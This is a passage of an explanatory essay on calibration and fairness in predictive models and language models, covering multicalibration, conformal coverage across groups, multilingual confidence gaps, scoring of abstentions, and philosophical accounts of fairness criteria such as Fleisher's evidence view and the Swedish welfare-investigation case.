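where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the requirement. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and making the smallest group ten times smaller multiplies it by about 32. A newer bound, in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), also depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm and also rises steeply as the target error shrinks. Computing time is a separate problem, because in general the procedure has to search through every group. Sometimes there is little to correct. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found a case where ordinary training had already produced low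 multicalibration error, although further correction usually helped.

Multicalibration does not solve the reference class problem. Emily's corrected score is 0.675, while the frequency for white women aged 20 is 0.70, and taking other facts about her into account could change that figure again. Hu raises this as an objection to the whole approach, arguing that some groups remain miscalibrated as long as a predictor is imperfect. Users still get a weaker but valuable guarantee. Someone who knows only that Emily belongs to one of the listed groups has little to gain by adjusting her score.

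The guarantee also depends on the labels and the recorded attributes. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a tool can be multicalibrated for arrests and still mislead about crime. If the lender records nothing that separates people who will repay from those who won't, the procedure cannot help those who will. Someone also has to choose the collection of groups, which the mathematics leaves open by design. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), for example, defines the problem so that the learner receives the groups together with the data.

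### Groups in a language model's reasoning

For a language model, the obvious groups are the topics people ask about. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, call topics such as medicine "externally important" because users need trustworthy scores there, whatever the effect on average accuracy. They call other groups "internally important" because they matter only for helping to predict errors. These groups are based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about that reasoning, such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, and had another language model answer them.

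One study tested calibration within groups of answers that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave to four sets of factual questions. When confidence was corrected only by topic, computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated. Their average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right. But when the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Judging from the percentages, the two groups together contained fewer than 100 answers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

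| Brier score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning only | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score on all four sets, by 4.5% to 15%, while calibration by topic stayed about the same. The reasoning groups alone did better than topics alone on three of the sets. They also improved calibration by topic, even though the procedure did not use the topics, so some of the errors that appear to depend on subject matter actually depend on how the model reached its answer.

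This doesn't require the written reasoning to be a faithful account of what happens inside the model, only that it is consistently associated with errors. However, Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can reduce the error only if they provide information about the predictor's mistakes that the topics do not, and even then an improvement isn't certain. The method also needs labelled answers that resemble the intended use, and each corrected predictor worked best on the benchmark that supplied its data. The guarantee is also weaker for small topics. Under the definition the researchers use, the squared calibration error allowed for a topic with 1% of the answers is 100 times that allowed for the whole set.

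### An overall guarantee that misses small groups

Some methods guarantee coverage instead of giving a probability. Coverage here means how often a set of possible answers contains the true one, not the share of questions a model answers. *Conformal prediction* uses a separate batch of labelled cases to set a threshold for including answers, so that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee holds on average over everyone.

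Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested how well this average holds for 12 groups defined by race and education. They predicted how 4,591 American adults had answered a five-option survey question about the effects of AI, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. With their most accurate predictor, the sets contained the true answer for 90.5% of people overall. Averaged over the splits, coverage ranged from 86.7% for black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian/other" category with some college education. Within a single split, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points.

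The standard remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, but this widened the gap within a single test to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger. The smallest group's threshold was based on only 32 people, and thresholds based on so few people vary a great deal. Pulling the small groups' thresholds towards the overall one reduced the gap to 13.3 points, only slightly below the original gap.

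Rafe and Das conclude that group-specific thresholds are not a dependable fix, but their average results are more favorable. With separate thresholds, every group's average coverage was at least 89.7%, and the range across groups shrank from 5.6 points to 3.8. Part of the 13.5-point gap must also be chance, because a test on 32 people has a standard error of about five points. Still, a developer normally sets the thresholds once, so a group with a bad threshold isn't helped by the fact that the errors would have averaged out over 100 attempts.

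### Reliability for one user

So far the model's failure rate has depended on which group a case belongs to. It follows that two people can use the same model and find it reliable to very different degrees. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues on this basis that reliability belongs to a model together with a user's *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the demands that the user makes on it. The chance of failure on the next task is

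P(failure) = Σ P(task type) × P(failure on that type).

Suppose a model fails on 1% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. For someone whose work is 95% routine, the failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. For someone whose work is 40% routine, it is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%. If failures are independent, the first person has a 67% chance of getting through 20 tasks without a failure, and the second has a 7% chance.

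The mix can also change which model is better. Suppose a second model fails on 4% of both kinds of task.

| Failure rate | 95% routine | 50% routine | 40% routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.95% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Second model | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The second model would score far higher than the first on a benchmark with equal numbers of routine and difficult tasks, but the first person would have twice as many failures after switching to it. The second model is the better choice only for people who have more than about 16% difficult tasks in their work.

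Zhao takes the idea from software engineering, where counting faults has long proved misleading. In a study of IBM products, about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Benchmarks of deliberately hard questions are good for finding faults, but they don't measure how often a particular user will encounter them.

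Calibration depends on the mix of tasks too. If the first model states 98% confidence on every task, it will look almost perfectly calibrated to the person with routine work, who sees it succeed 98.05% of the time, but overconfident to the other person, who sees it succeed 87.6% of the time. If it states 99% on routine tasks and 80% on difficult ones, it is calibrated for both people and for any other mix of these tasks. Since a developer rarely knows every user's mix, this is a strong practical argument for calibrating within task types.

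A user profile works only if tasks of the same type are equally hard for everyone, which brings back the reference class problem. Zhao cites a study in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning changed the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Two people could therefore ask for the same thing and get very different results because they format their requests differently. A new user also has no record, so the developer has to use a profile from similar users and decide who counts as similar.

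When the profile is uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range. If between 5% and 30% of a person's tasks are difficult, the first model's failure rate is between 1.95% and 6.7%. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it reflects the uncertainty. Nobody has yet tested Zhao's full framework, and an average over ordinary use does not describe how often the model fails under attack, because an attacker will choose whatever input makes it fail.

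### Choosing the groups

An evaluator should start with the decision being made, which determines whose cases to sample. A company choosing a model for billing questions has little reason to test it on chemistry. But a group's share of use should not decide how much the group matters. If Swahili speakers are 1% of users, and a model fails them 20% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time, its overall failure rate is only 1.19%. That figure is accurate and would help the company budget for complaints, but it almost completely hides how badly the model serves Swahili speakers.

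Moral reasons can justify checking a group however small it is. Eva would settle in advance which groups are socially significant and require fairness only for those. That makes the task manageable, but Stewart gives a good reason not to treat the list as permanent. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he imagines a ruler who persecutes everyone born between nine and ten in the morning. Hour of birth would then matter a great deal, although no standard list of protected groups includes it. The General Motors court worried that recognizing combinations would open a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes. An evaluator can avoid that by asking who could be seriously harmed by this use of the model, instead of listing every combination the data allow.

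A group can be worth including for predictive reasons even if nobody would complain about its treatment. One example is the group of answers whose reasoning considers several options. The evaluator can drop such a group if including it doesn't improve predictions on new data. That test would be wrong for a group included on moral grounds, because its members are entitled to a check even if the check leaves the average unchanged.

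Sometimes the two kinds of reason support the same choice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Ignoring ancestry would make predictions worse for the people most at risk, but relying on ancestry alone would miss the differences among those people. Multicalibration requires the developer to predict accurately both for Ashkenazi Jews and for everyone else, even if this leads to more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews.

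The reasons for prioritising different groups and tasks conflict when labelled data are scarce. Extra labels for a common task may improve average accuracy the most, while a small group that could suffer serious harm may have too few cases to check. If a method succeeds in 29 of 32 cases from such a group, its true success rate could plausibly be between 76% and 97%. The developer should then collect more of these cases or publish the range, because the overall average doesn't show how well the method works for that group.

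## Language models outside the setting they were tuned for

Developers usually have far more labelled cases in English than in other languages, so they may want to set a model's thresholds on English data and use them everywhere. This is safe only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* with 25 *decision models* in 14 languages. These are language models that return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. Software can use one to decide which department should handle a request, or whether a message is harmful. The software accepts the top option if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or another system.

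Du and colleagues compared each language with English on the same questions. Every model was less accurate in every other language, by 3.5 percentage points on average, but average confidence fell by only 1.8 points. They also found, for each model, the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and applied it to the other languages. The table shows the results for five of those languages.

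| | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| French | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.5% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%. The models still accepted 80% of the Tamil questions, compared with 85% of the English ones, so a developer who tracked only how many questions were passed on would see little sign of the higher error rate.

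The Tamil average also combines two distinct groups of models. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A developer with Tamil users may therefore gain more from choosing a different base model than from adjusting scores.

These results favour calibration within each language when one threshold is used across languages. The extra errors arise largely because the same score means a higher risk of error in Tamil than in English. Calibration would ensure that no score above the threshold carried more risk than the developer had agreed to. The accepted answers might still be less accurate in one language than the other, since one might have more answers close to the threshold.

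### What recalibration can repair

The usual repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw score for each option by a number, the temperature, before the scores are turned into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Du and colleagues fitted a temperature for each language on 500 labelled questions, which cut the average calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature in the other languages overcorrected and left the models 2.1 points underconfident.

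A developer can also choose a new threshold for each language. With 50 labelled questions, this gave 93.7% accuracy on new questions, and with 500 it gave 94.9%. But to get back to 95% in Tamil, the models could accept only 60% of the questions. They made more mistakes in Tamil, and their confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers less well (an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.90 in English).

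Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found a much more extreme case in 16 African languages. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions that professionals translated into each language. Seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were right about half as often as in English. Their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English. Grimbly then let each model answer its most confident questions first, and measured what share of the questions it could answer while keeping its error rate no higher than on the full English test. The average was only 7.6%.

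Low accuracy explains part of this. Suppose a model gets 80% of the English questions right but only 40% of the Swahili ones. Even if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer only 500 of 1,000 Swahili questions, 400 right and 100 wrong, before its error rate exceeded the English 20%. Grimbly's figure for a perfect ranking is 50.8%. Poor ranking accounts for the rest of the drop, from 50.8% to 7.6%.

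Recalibration did not help with this second problem. Grimbly used Platt scaling, which fits a rising curve that converts each old confidence score into a new one. Calibration error in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer stayed at 7.5% on the half of the data used for checking.

The reason is simple. If *f* is the rising curve, *c* an answer's confidence and τ the threshold, then

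*c* > τ exactly when *f*(*c*) > *f*(τ).

Suppose a model's three most confident answers score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, and only the first and third are right. Recalibration might change the scores to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.43, which would be much closer to how often answers like these are right. But the wrong answer would still rank second. For any share of questions the developer wants the model to answer, the threshold would be different, but the model would give the same answers and make the same mistakes as before.

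Recalibrating each language separately can change how Swahili answers rank against English ones, so that a single confidence threshold accepts fewer Swahili answers and more English ones. But it cannot help identify which Swahili answers are more reliable.

Better separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones takes new information about the answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared recalibration with a trained selector on trivia questions that Qwen3-14B had answered. Recalibrating the model's own confidence improved its Brier score from 0.31 to 0.19 but left the AUROC at 0.78. A separate selector trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong raised the AUROC to 0.85. Averaged over two thresholds, the selector released answers to 31% of the questions instead of 20%, and the error rate among released answers fell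 from 23% to 14.5%.

When the selector was used on a second set of questions without refitting, 43% of the answers it released were wrong. It again beat the recalibrated confidence, but under a score that penalized mistakes it did worse than a system that never answers.

For deciding which questions to hand to a person, then, Grimbly's results favour ranking ability over calibration.

### Which questions to compare

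The gap between 0.60 and 0.82 could mean that the models are worse at judging their own answers in African languages. It could also mean that the questions are harder for the models in those languages, and that confidence is a poor guide to correctness on hard questions in any language. Grimbly tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing against different English questions.

| English questions used | African AUROC compared with English |
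|---|---|
| All of them | 0.22 lower |
| All, after discarding right answers at random until accuracy matches | 0.22 lower |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | about the same |
| All, compared at equal English difficulty | 0.12 to 0.20 lower |

The second row rules out having fewer right answers as the sole explanation for the gap. The apparently better result for the African languages in the third row mostly reflects how badly confidence works on hard English questions, with an English AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. In the last row, Grimbly compared questions that were equally hard for other models in English, and most of the gap returned. Even then, the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the cause remains unclear.

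How well calibrated the models look in the African languages also depends on which English questions are used for comparison. Their calibration error in the African languages was 0.19 higher than on all the English questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, where they were often confidently wrong.

I think the raw gap is the right one for deciding whether to use a model in Swahili, because users will ask all their questions, not just a matched sample. The adjusted gaps matter to a developer deciding what to fix. If the questions are harder for the model, it needs to get better at Swahili, but if its confidence is less reliable, a better way of judging answers might be enough.

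How a benchmark is translated also affects measured accuracy. Du and colleagues tested the same models on human and language-model translations of two benchmarks, and accuracy was higher on the language-model translations in all 23 comparisons. On XNLI, accuracy was 87% on the language-model translation, 81% on the human translation and 91% in English. A developer who tests other languages by having a language model translate an English benchmark may therefore underestimate the gap in accuracy between English and those languages.

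A low calibration error can also be a sign that a model knows very little. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in eight model families and over 100 languages. On translated exam questions, LLaMA3's calibration error averaged 4.6% in English and 23.1% in the other languages. Its results for French and Yoruba show that calibration error can be misleading.

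| LLaMA3 | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 0.80 | 61% |
| French | 13.9% | 0.71 | 51% |
| Yoruba | 8.2% | 0.58 | 27% |

The model's accuracy in Yoruba is barely above the 25% that guessing would give on these four-option questions, yet it is better calibrated in Yoruba than in French. Judging by calibration alone would therefore make Yoruba speakers look better served than French speakers. In Yoruba, the model is much like the constant forecaster described earlier, which was useless even though it was calibrated.

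There is also no one standard correction for languages other than English. Outside English, the decision models were mostly overconfident, but LLaMA3 was underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

### When the task matters more than the language

Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, reports an apparently opposite result for three decision models aimed at 27 European languages. Imam compared confidence with accuracy on reading and topic questions that matched across 26 of these languages. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation across languages of 1.5 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce with 400 questions per language. But across 11 data sources, the same model ranged from 7 points underconfident to 9 points overconfident. All three models were overconfident on general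 knowledge and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical.

The overall figure did not show this. The largest model had a calibration error of 0.016 over all the questions together, but 0.035 when Imam calculated it within each source and then averaged the results. Errors in opposite directions had largely cancelled out in the overall figure, as in Levinstein's example of weather and toadstools.

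A single temperature cannot fix both errors, because lowering confidence everywhere would improve calibration on knowledge but worsen it on grammar. Imam estimates that the best temperatures for the separate sources range from about 0.25 to 2.5.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In French, Spanish and German, Du and colleagues found that confidence lagged behind accuracy by less than one point, too little to distinguish from the noise in Imam's comparison. The lag was largest in three non-European languages, Swahili, Tamil and Thai. Imam's comparison also relied partly on topic questions, on which Du and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in other languages.

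Du and colleagues also saw large differences between tasks. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. On safety questions in Swahili, confidence fell 11.6 points less than accuracy. Imam concludes that a known task in a new language needs less recalibration than a new task does. That seems reasonable for well-resourced European languages but risky for Swahili, where the developer should check each combination of task and language that matters. Multicalibration can correct confidence for many of these combinations at once if there are enough labelled cases.

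Even a smaller change of setting than a new language or task can shift error rates. Imam chose a threshold that gave 5% errors on one half of an English benchmark, and the same threshold gave 8.9% on the other half. A threshold chosen on the second half was too strict for the first, where it gave 2.4% errors but accepted only 61% of the questions.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how much work the models could safely take over. The largest model answered 73% of the yes-or-no grammar questions correctly, but it could handle only 8% of them without an error rate above 5%. On Swiss court rulings, it was right 79% of the time, no better than always answering "no", and could handle only 1.5% of the cases under the same limit. Across sources and models, the share a model could handle had a rank correlation of 0.98 with AUROC and 0.91 with accuracy.

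Imam founded the company that sells Zuse, trained almost every version only once, and used these same questions to choose between versions. The overall scores therefore probably overstate how well Zuse performs. The pattern by task is more believable because it appears at all three sizes and doesn't make the product look good.

### Equal errors or equal coverage

When a model can decline to answer, two groups can have the same error rate but very different coverage, meaning the share of questions the model answers. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from applying the average results of Du and colleagues to 1,000 requests in each language.

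| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 808 | 720 | 570 |
| Accepted and wrong | 42 | 80 | 30 |
| Passed on | 150 | 200 | 400 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Coverage | 85% | 80% | 60% |

With its own threshold, Tamil has the same error rate as English, but the model leaves 400 requests unanswered instead of 150. Requiring 85% coverage in Tamil would probably push the error rate above 10%, because the model would be even less confident in the extra answers. Each language has its own curve of error rate rising with coverage, and the two languages can have the same error rate and coverage only where their curves meet.

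Moving from the English threshold to the stricter one prevents 50 wrong answers and withholds 150 right ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as withholding a right one. That may well be true for a medical query but not for a request to turn on the lights. The developer can use calibration to estimate how many wrong answers and withheld right answers to expect, but not to decide whether Tamil speakers should have more mistakes or fewer answers.

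Any comparison therefore has to include coverage alongside the error rate. A report that accepted answers are 95% accurate in both languages would be true but would omit the main difference between the languages, which is the share of answers accepted.

### How to score "I don't know"

How often a model abstains depends partly on how developers score it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to guess when their answers are graded only as right or wrong. Under such grading, a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A guess that is right with probability *p* therefore scores *p* on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

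Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, Model A responds "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 4 right. Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60, even though Model B has given 36 false answers and Model A has given none. Developers who use scores like this to choose between models and training methods will tend to favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for false answers can outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing, so they want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

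The obvious change is to subtract points for mistakes. With a penalty of 1, Model A still scores 60 and Model B drops to 28. With a penalty of *L*, answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the rule of Lei and colleagues when refusals carry no penalty.

A model can't adjust its caution to a penalty for wrong answers that the question doesn't state. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested a simple method of reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so it appeared to make the models worse. Under open rubrics, versions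 of it improved the scores at every penalty, including zero.

Without it, all four models were overconfident. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, each model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had answered no questions.

Open rubrics test whether a model can follow a stated standard of caution. But people who ask about a medicine or a filing deadline rarely say how bad a mistake would be, so a model that does well with stated penalties could still misjudge unstated ones.

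In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and rank models under a range of penalties. The table shows some older models' results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and their scores under penalties of 1 and 2, all rounded to whole numbers.

| | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
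|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 43% | 48% | −5 | −54 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 61% | −23 | −83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 29% | 36% | −7 | −43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 5% | 20% | −15 | −34 |
| A system that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o is much more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku but scores worse under either penalty. The last row has the best score, which is correct given the penalties, but also shows why such scores should always be read alongside coverage. Ravikumar suggests adding a proper scoring rule for the answers a model gives, to check that its confidence matches how often it is right. These proposals favour judging models by the harm their errors do, but don't specify who sets the penalty.

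### When abstention falls on some users more than others

Penalties for mistakes could make models much less useful to some people. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. If it reaches that level on most English medical questions but few Swahili ones, it will score best by declining to answer most of the Swahili ones. Ravikumar points out that an overall abstention rate would hide this difference.

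The model may abstain more in Swahili because it can answer fewer questions correctly in that language. Ravikumar distinguishes this from abstaining more on equally difficult questions, which is harder to defend. To tell the two apart, Ravikumar would match the questions for difficulty and then compare accuracy on the answered ones in each language.

This check is sensible but may be hard to carry out. Grimbly found that a question's difficulty in English only weakly predicted its difficulty in the African languages (a correlation of 0.35 on AfriMMLU), so it is unclear which questions would count as equally difficult. Accuracy among answered questions also depends on the mix of easy and borderline cases, as error rates did in the forum example.

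A more direct check is to find out what the model would have said. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let a model abstain and then make it give its best guess anyway. This reveals how many of the withheld answers were right. They used it to compare ways of asking for caution on questions about obscure facts. If a wrong answer counts as a positive case and withholding it as a flag, the results for GPT-5 mini were:

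| | Coverage | False positive rate (right answers withheld) | Miss rate (wrong answers given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" when unsure | 29% | 53% | 12% |
| Told the payoffs, asked for its confidence and given principles of honesty | 56% | 19% | 36% |

The plain instruction suppressed more than half of the right answers, and with a small Llama model it reduced coverage to 0.2%. The second method was more selective, but the model would still have scored better by abstaining on every question it answered. The payoffs were 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 70% likely to be right. It was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered.

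An evaluator could run Zong and colleagues' test separately in each language, which they did not do. If forced guesses in Swahili are right 20% of the time, withholding them is reasonable, but if they are right 85% of the time and the English threshold is 70%, the model is denying Swahili speakers answers that it would give to English speakers. Error-rate balance is a useful warning sign here because users would complain about having a higher share of right answers withheld in their language. But it doesn't show whether the developer could have avoided the gap, which Lazar and Stone would want to know.

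The harm also depends on what happens after the model abstains. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, studied systems in which a small model hands the questions it is least confident about to a larger, better one. They tested three pairs of models on three tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When the small model handed over the least confident half of all its questions, the share handed over differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. English questions often got the least help. On average, 44% of them went to the larger model, compared with 53% of Bangla questions.

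Giving every language equal access to the larger model removed this gap with little loss in overall accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% in English and fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other three languages. In the case with the 30-point gap, equal access lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 56.3% in the language that already had the least accurate answers.

Giving some languages more access to the larger model was harder to justify on the knowledge and reasoning questions, because low confidence barely predicted which mistakes that model would correct (an AUROC of 0.51).

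## Whether the criteria are requirements, evidence or the wrong question

Suppose the developer finds that the checker flags 20% of correct Swahili answers but only 5% of correct English ones. The right response depends on the role equal error rates play in fairness. If fairness requires them, the checker is unfair until the gap is gone. If they are one value among several, the developer can accept the gap to gain something more important, such as more reliable flags. If the gap is only evidence of unfairness, the developer should look for its cause. A critic might say that the error rates are a distraction from what matters, which is what happens to the people whose answers are held back.

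Most of the philosophers discussed so far treat their preferred criterion as a requirement, or at least as a candidate for one. *On values in fairness optimization with machine learning* (2025) represents the trade-off view, treating fairness as part of a multi-objective optimization problem, in which a developer pursues several goals at once. The philosopher Will Fleisher objects to counting a statistic as part of fairness, even a part that other values can outweigh. The same error rates can result from deliberate discrimination, neglect or something innocent, so the rates themselves are unlikely to be what makes a system unfair.

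### Fleisher's evidence account

Fleisher argues that no statistical criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, and gives a series of counterexamples. In one, a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Lead paint left untreated could poison a child and treatment is fairly cheap, so the city gives every house the top score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. This violates even the weaker form of group calibration, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. A defender of calibration could reply that a 10 here is really an order to treat the house, and that the city could publish calibrated risks and still treat every house.

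In another case, which Fleisher takes from Eva, a bank scores loan applicants by postcode alone. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, so the scores are calibrated by race. But the bank chose this method to turn away black applicants, who mostly live in poorer areas. Calibration is therefore not enough for fairness.

Fleisher concludes that meeting or violating a criterion is evidence about fairness, much as fingerprints on a weapon are evidence about a murder. Detectives look for fingerprints even though a murderer can wear gloves and someone can steal an innocent person's weapon. The evaluator should first ask which moral reasons apply and what is known about the causes, then work out what results a fair system would produce and compare them with the actual results.

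Bayes' rule makes the role of background knowledge precise:

odds of unfairness after seeing the gap = odds before × P(gap | unfair) / P(gap | fair).

If 80% of unfair systems and 10% of fair ones have such a gap, finding it multiplies the odds of unfairness by 8. If 80% of fair systems also have it, the odds stay the same.

Fleisher resolves the conflict between criteria by treating them as evidence. Suppose a credit score helps consumers judge whether they could repay a loan. A fair score should mean the same thing for black and white users, so we expect it to be calibrated. If the two groups repay at different rates, the impossibility theorems imply that even a fair score will have unequal error rates. A calibration gap would therefore be evidence that the score is unfair, but the gap in error rates is not.

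Fleisher reaches the opposite verdict on COMPAS, arguing that the gap in false positive rates outweighs the evidence from calibration because it concerns who is needlessly detained. This is less convincing as a claim about the tool. Black and white defendants had different rearrest rates, so any calibrated but imperfect tool would probably have shown a similar gap. Fleisher answers that the difference in rearrest rates results from injustice, which the tool compounds. That may well be true, but it is a finding about society, and ProPublica's base rates already pointed to it. Loan repayment rates may reflect past injustice too. The main difference between the two cases is that detention does more harm than a misleading credit score, which would make an injustice more serious without making the gap stronger evidence of one.

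### Contextualism

Contextualists agree that the right criterion varies from case to case, but they hold that it is a requirement wherever it applies. In one of their examples, a school gives money to students who are likely to drop out without it. Contextualists argue that fairness in this case requires equal false positive rates for black and white students.

Fleisher keeps the example but supposes that the school deliberately directs more of the money to black students, to redress past wrongs. The false positive rates now differ, yet the programme still seems fair. Someone who didn't know the school's aim would have been right to investigate the gap, and learning the aim would have explained it. On the evidence account, the gap can justify an investigation even if the programme turns out to be fair, while a contextualist has to say that the school's aim creates a new context with new requirements.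 Fleisher thinks contextualism is ad hoc for this reason, and because it tends to multiply kinds of fairness to save the statistical criteria.

The example will persuade only people who think such affirmative action is fair, which Fleisher acknowledges is controversial. Fleisher also suggests a version in which the school gives money to every student, but that isn't a counterexample to error-rate balance, because the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups. The evidence account still has a practical advantage, since evaluators can use it without first settling what fairness requires in every context.

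### A gap that base rates cannot explain

A Swedish case is a better test of the criteria than COMPAS. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming an allowance for looking after sick children. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the model selected 5,082 and the agency selected the other 1,047 at random.

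The random cases show how often each group makes mistakes, regardless of the model's output. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select a woman as a man. Among people who had made no mistakes, it selected women more than 1.7 times as often as men.

The gap could still have an innocent explanation, because two groups can have the same base rate but a different mix of cases, as on the politics and gardening forums. The agency investigated only about 6,000 of 977,730 applications, so the model would select more women if more women than men had very high risks, even if the average risk were the same for both. The flags were nearly as reliable for women as for men (1.08 times more reliable for men), which fits this explanation. Checking it would require the model's input variables, which the agency refused to disclose. The gap is therefore strong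 evidence of a defect but not proof, and it is up to the agency to explain it.

Closing the gap in false positive rates wouldn't necessarily remove the defect. The agency could equalize the rates by investigating extra men at random, but no woman would be better off. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it changes the evidence of unfairness without changing the unfairness itself.

### Choosing the convenient reading

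The results for people with a foreign background are harder to interpret. Among people who had made no mistakes, the model selected those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background. But its selections of people with a foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often. A critic can cite the error rates as evidence that the model is too hard on this group, and the agency can cite the predictive values as evidence that it is, if anything, too lenient. The evidence account has no rule for combining the two, so an evaluator can wait for the results and then decide which one to explain away with background knowledge.

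The agency's conduct shows that this is a real danger. When its supervisory authority concluded in 2018 that the model failed to treat people equally, the agency questioned whether the authority's tests were accepted ones. It later designed its own test, which has two main steps:

1. Compare each group's share of the people the model selects with its share of the random sample. The group passes unless its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points.
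2. If it fails, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes the model finds. The group passes if these differ by no more than 10 points.

Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through this test, and the model passed. A model that investigated only women would also pass. Women would fail the first step, but they would make up 100% of the people selected and 100% of the mistakes found, so they would pass the second step. Men would pass it too, with 0% of each. It is unclear whether the agency has ever used the test.

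Fleisher's procedure offers some protection, because the evaluator is supposed to work out what to expect from a fair system before judging the results. But this helps only if the evaluator writes down in advance those expectations, the explanations that would excuse a gap, and the data that would support each explanation. For instance, anyone who blames a gap on base rates should have to produce a random sample. When an unexpected explanation turns out to be right, the evaluator can publish it next to the original verdict.

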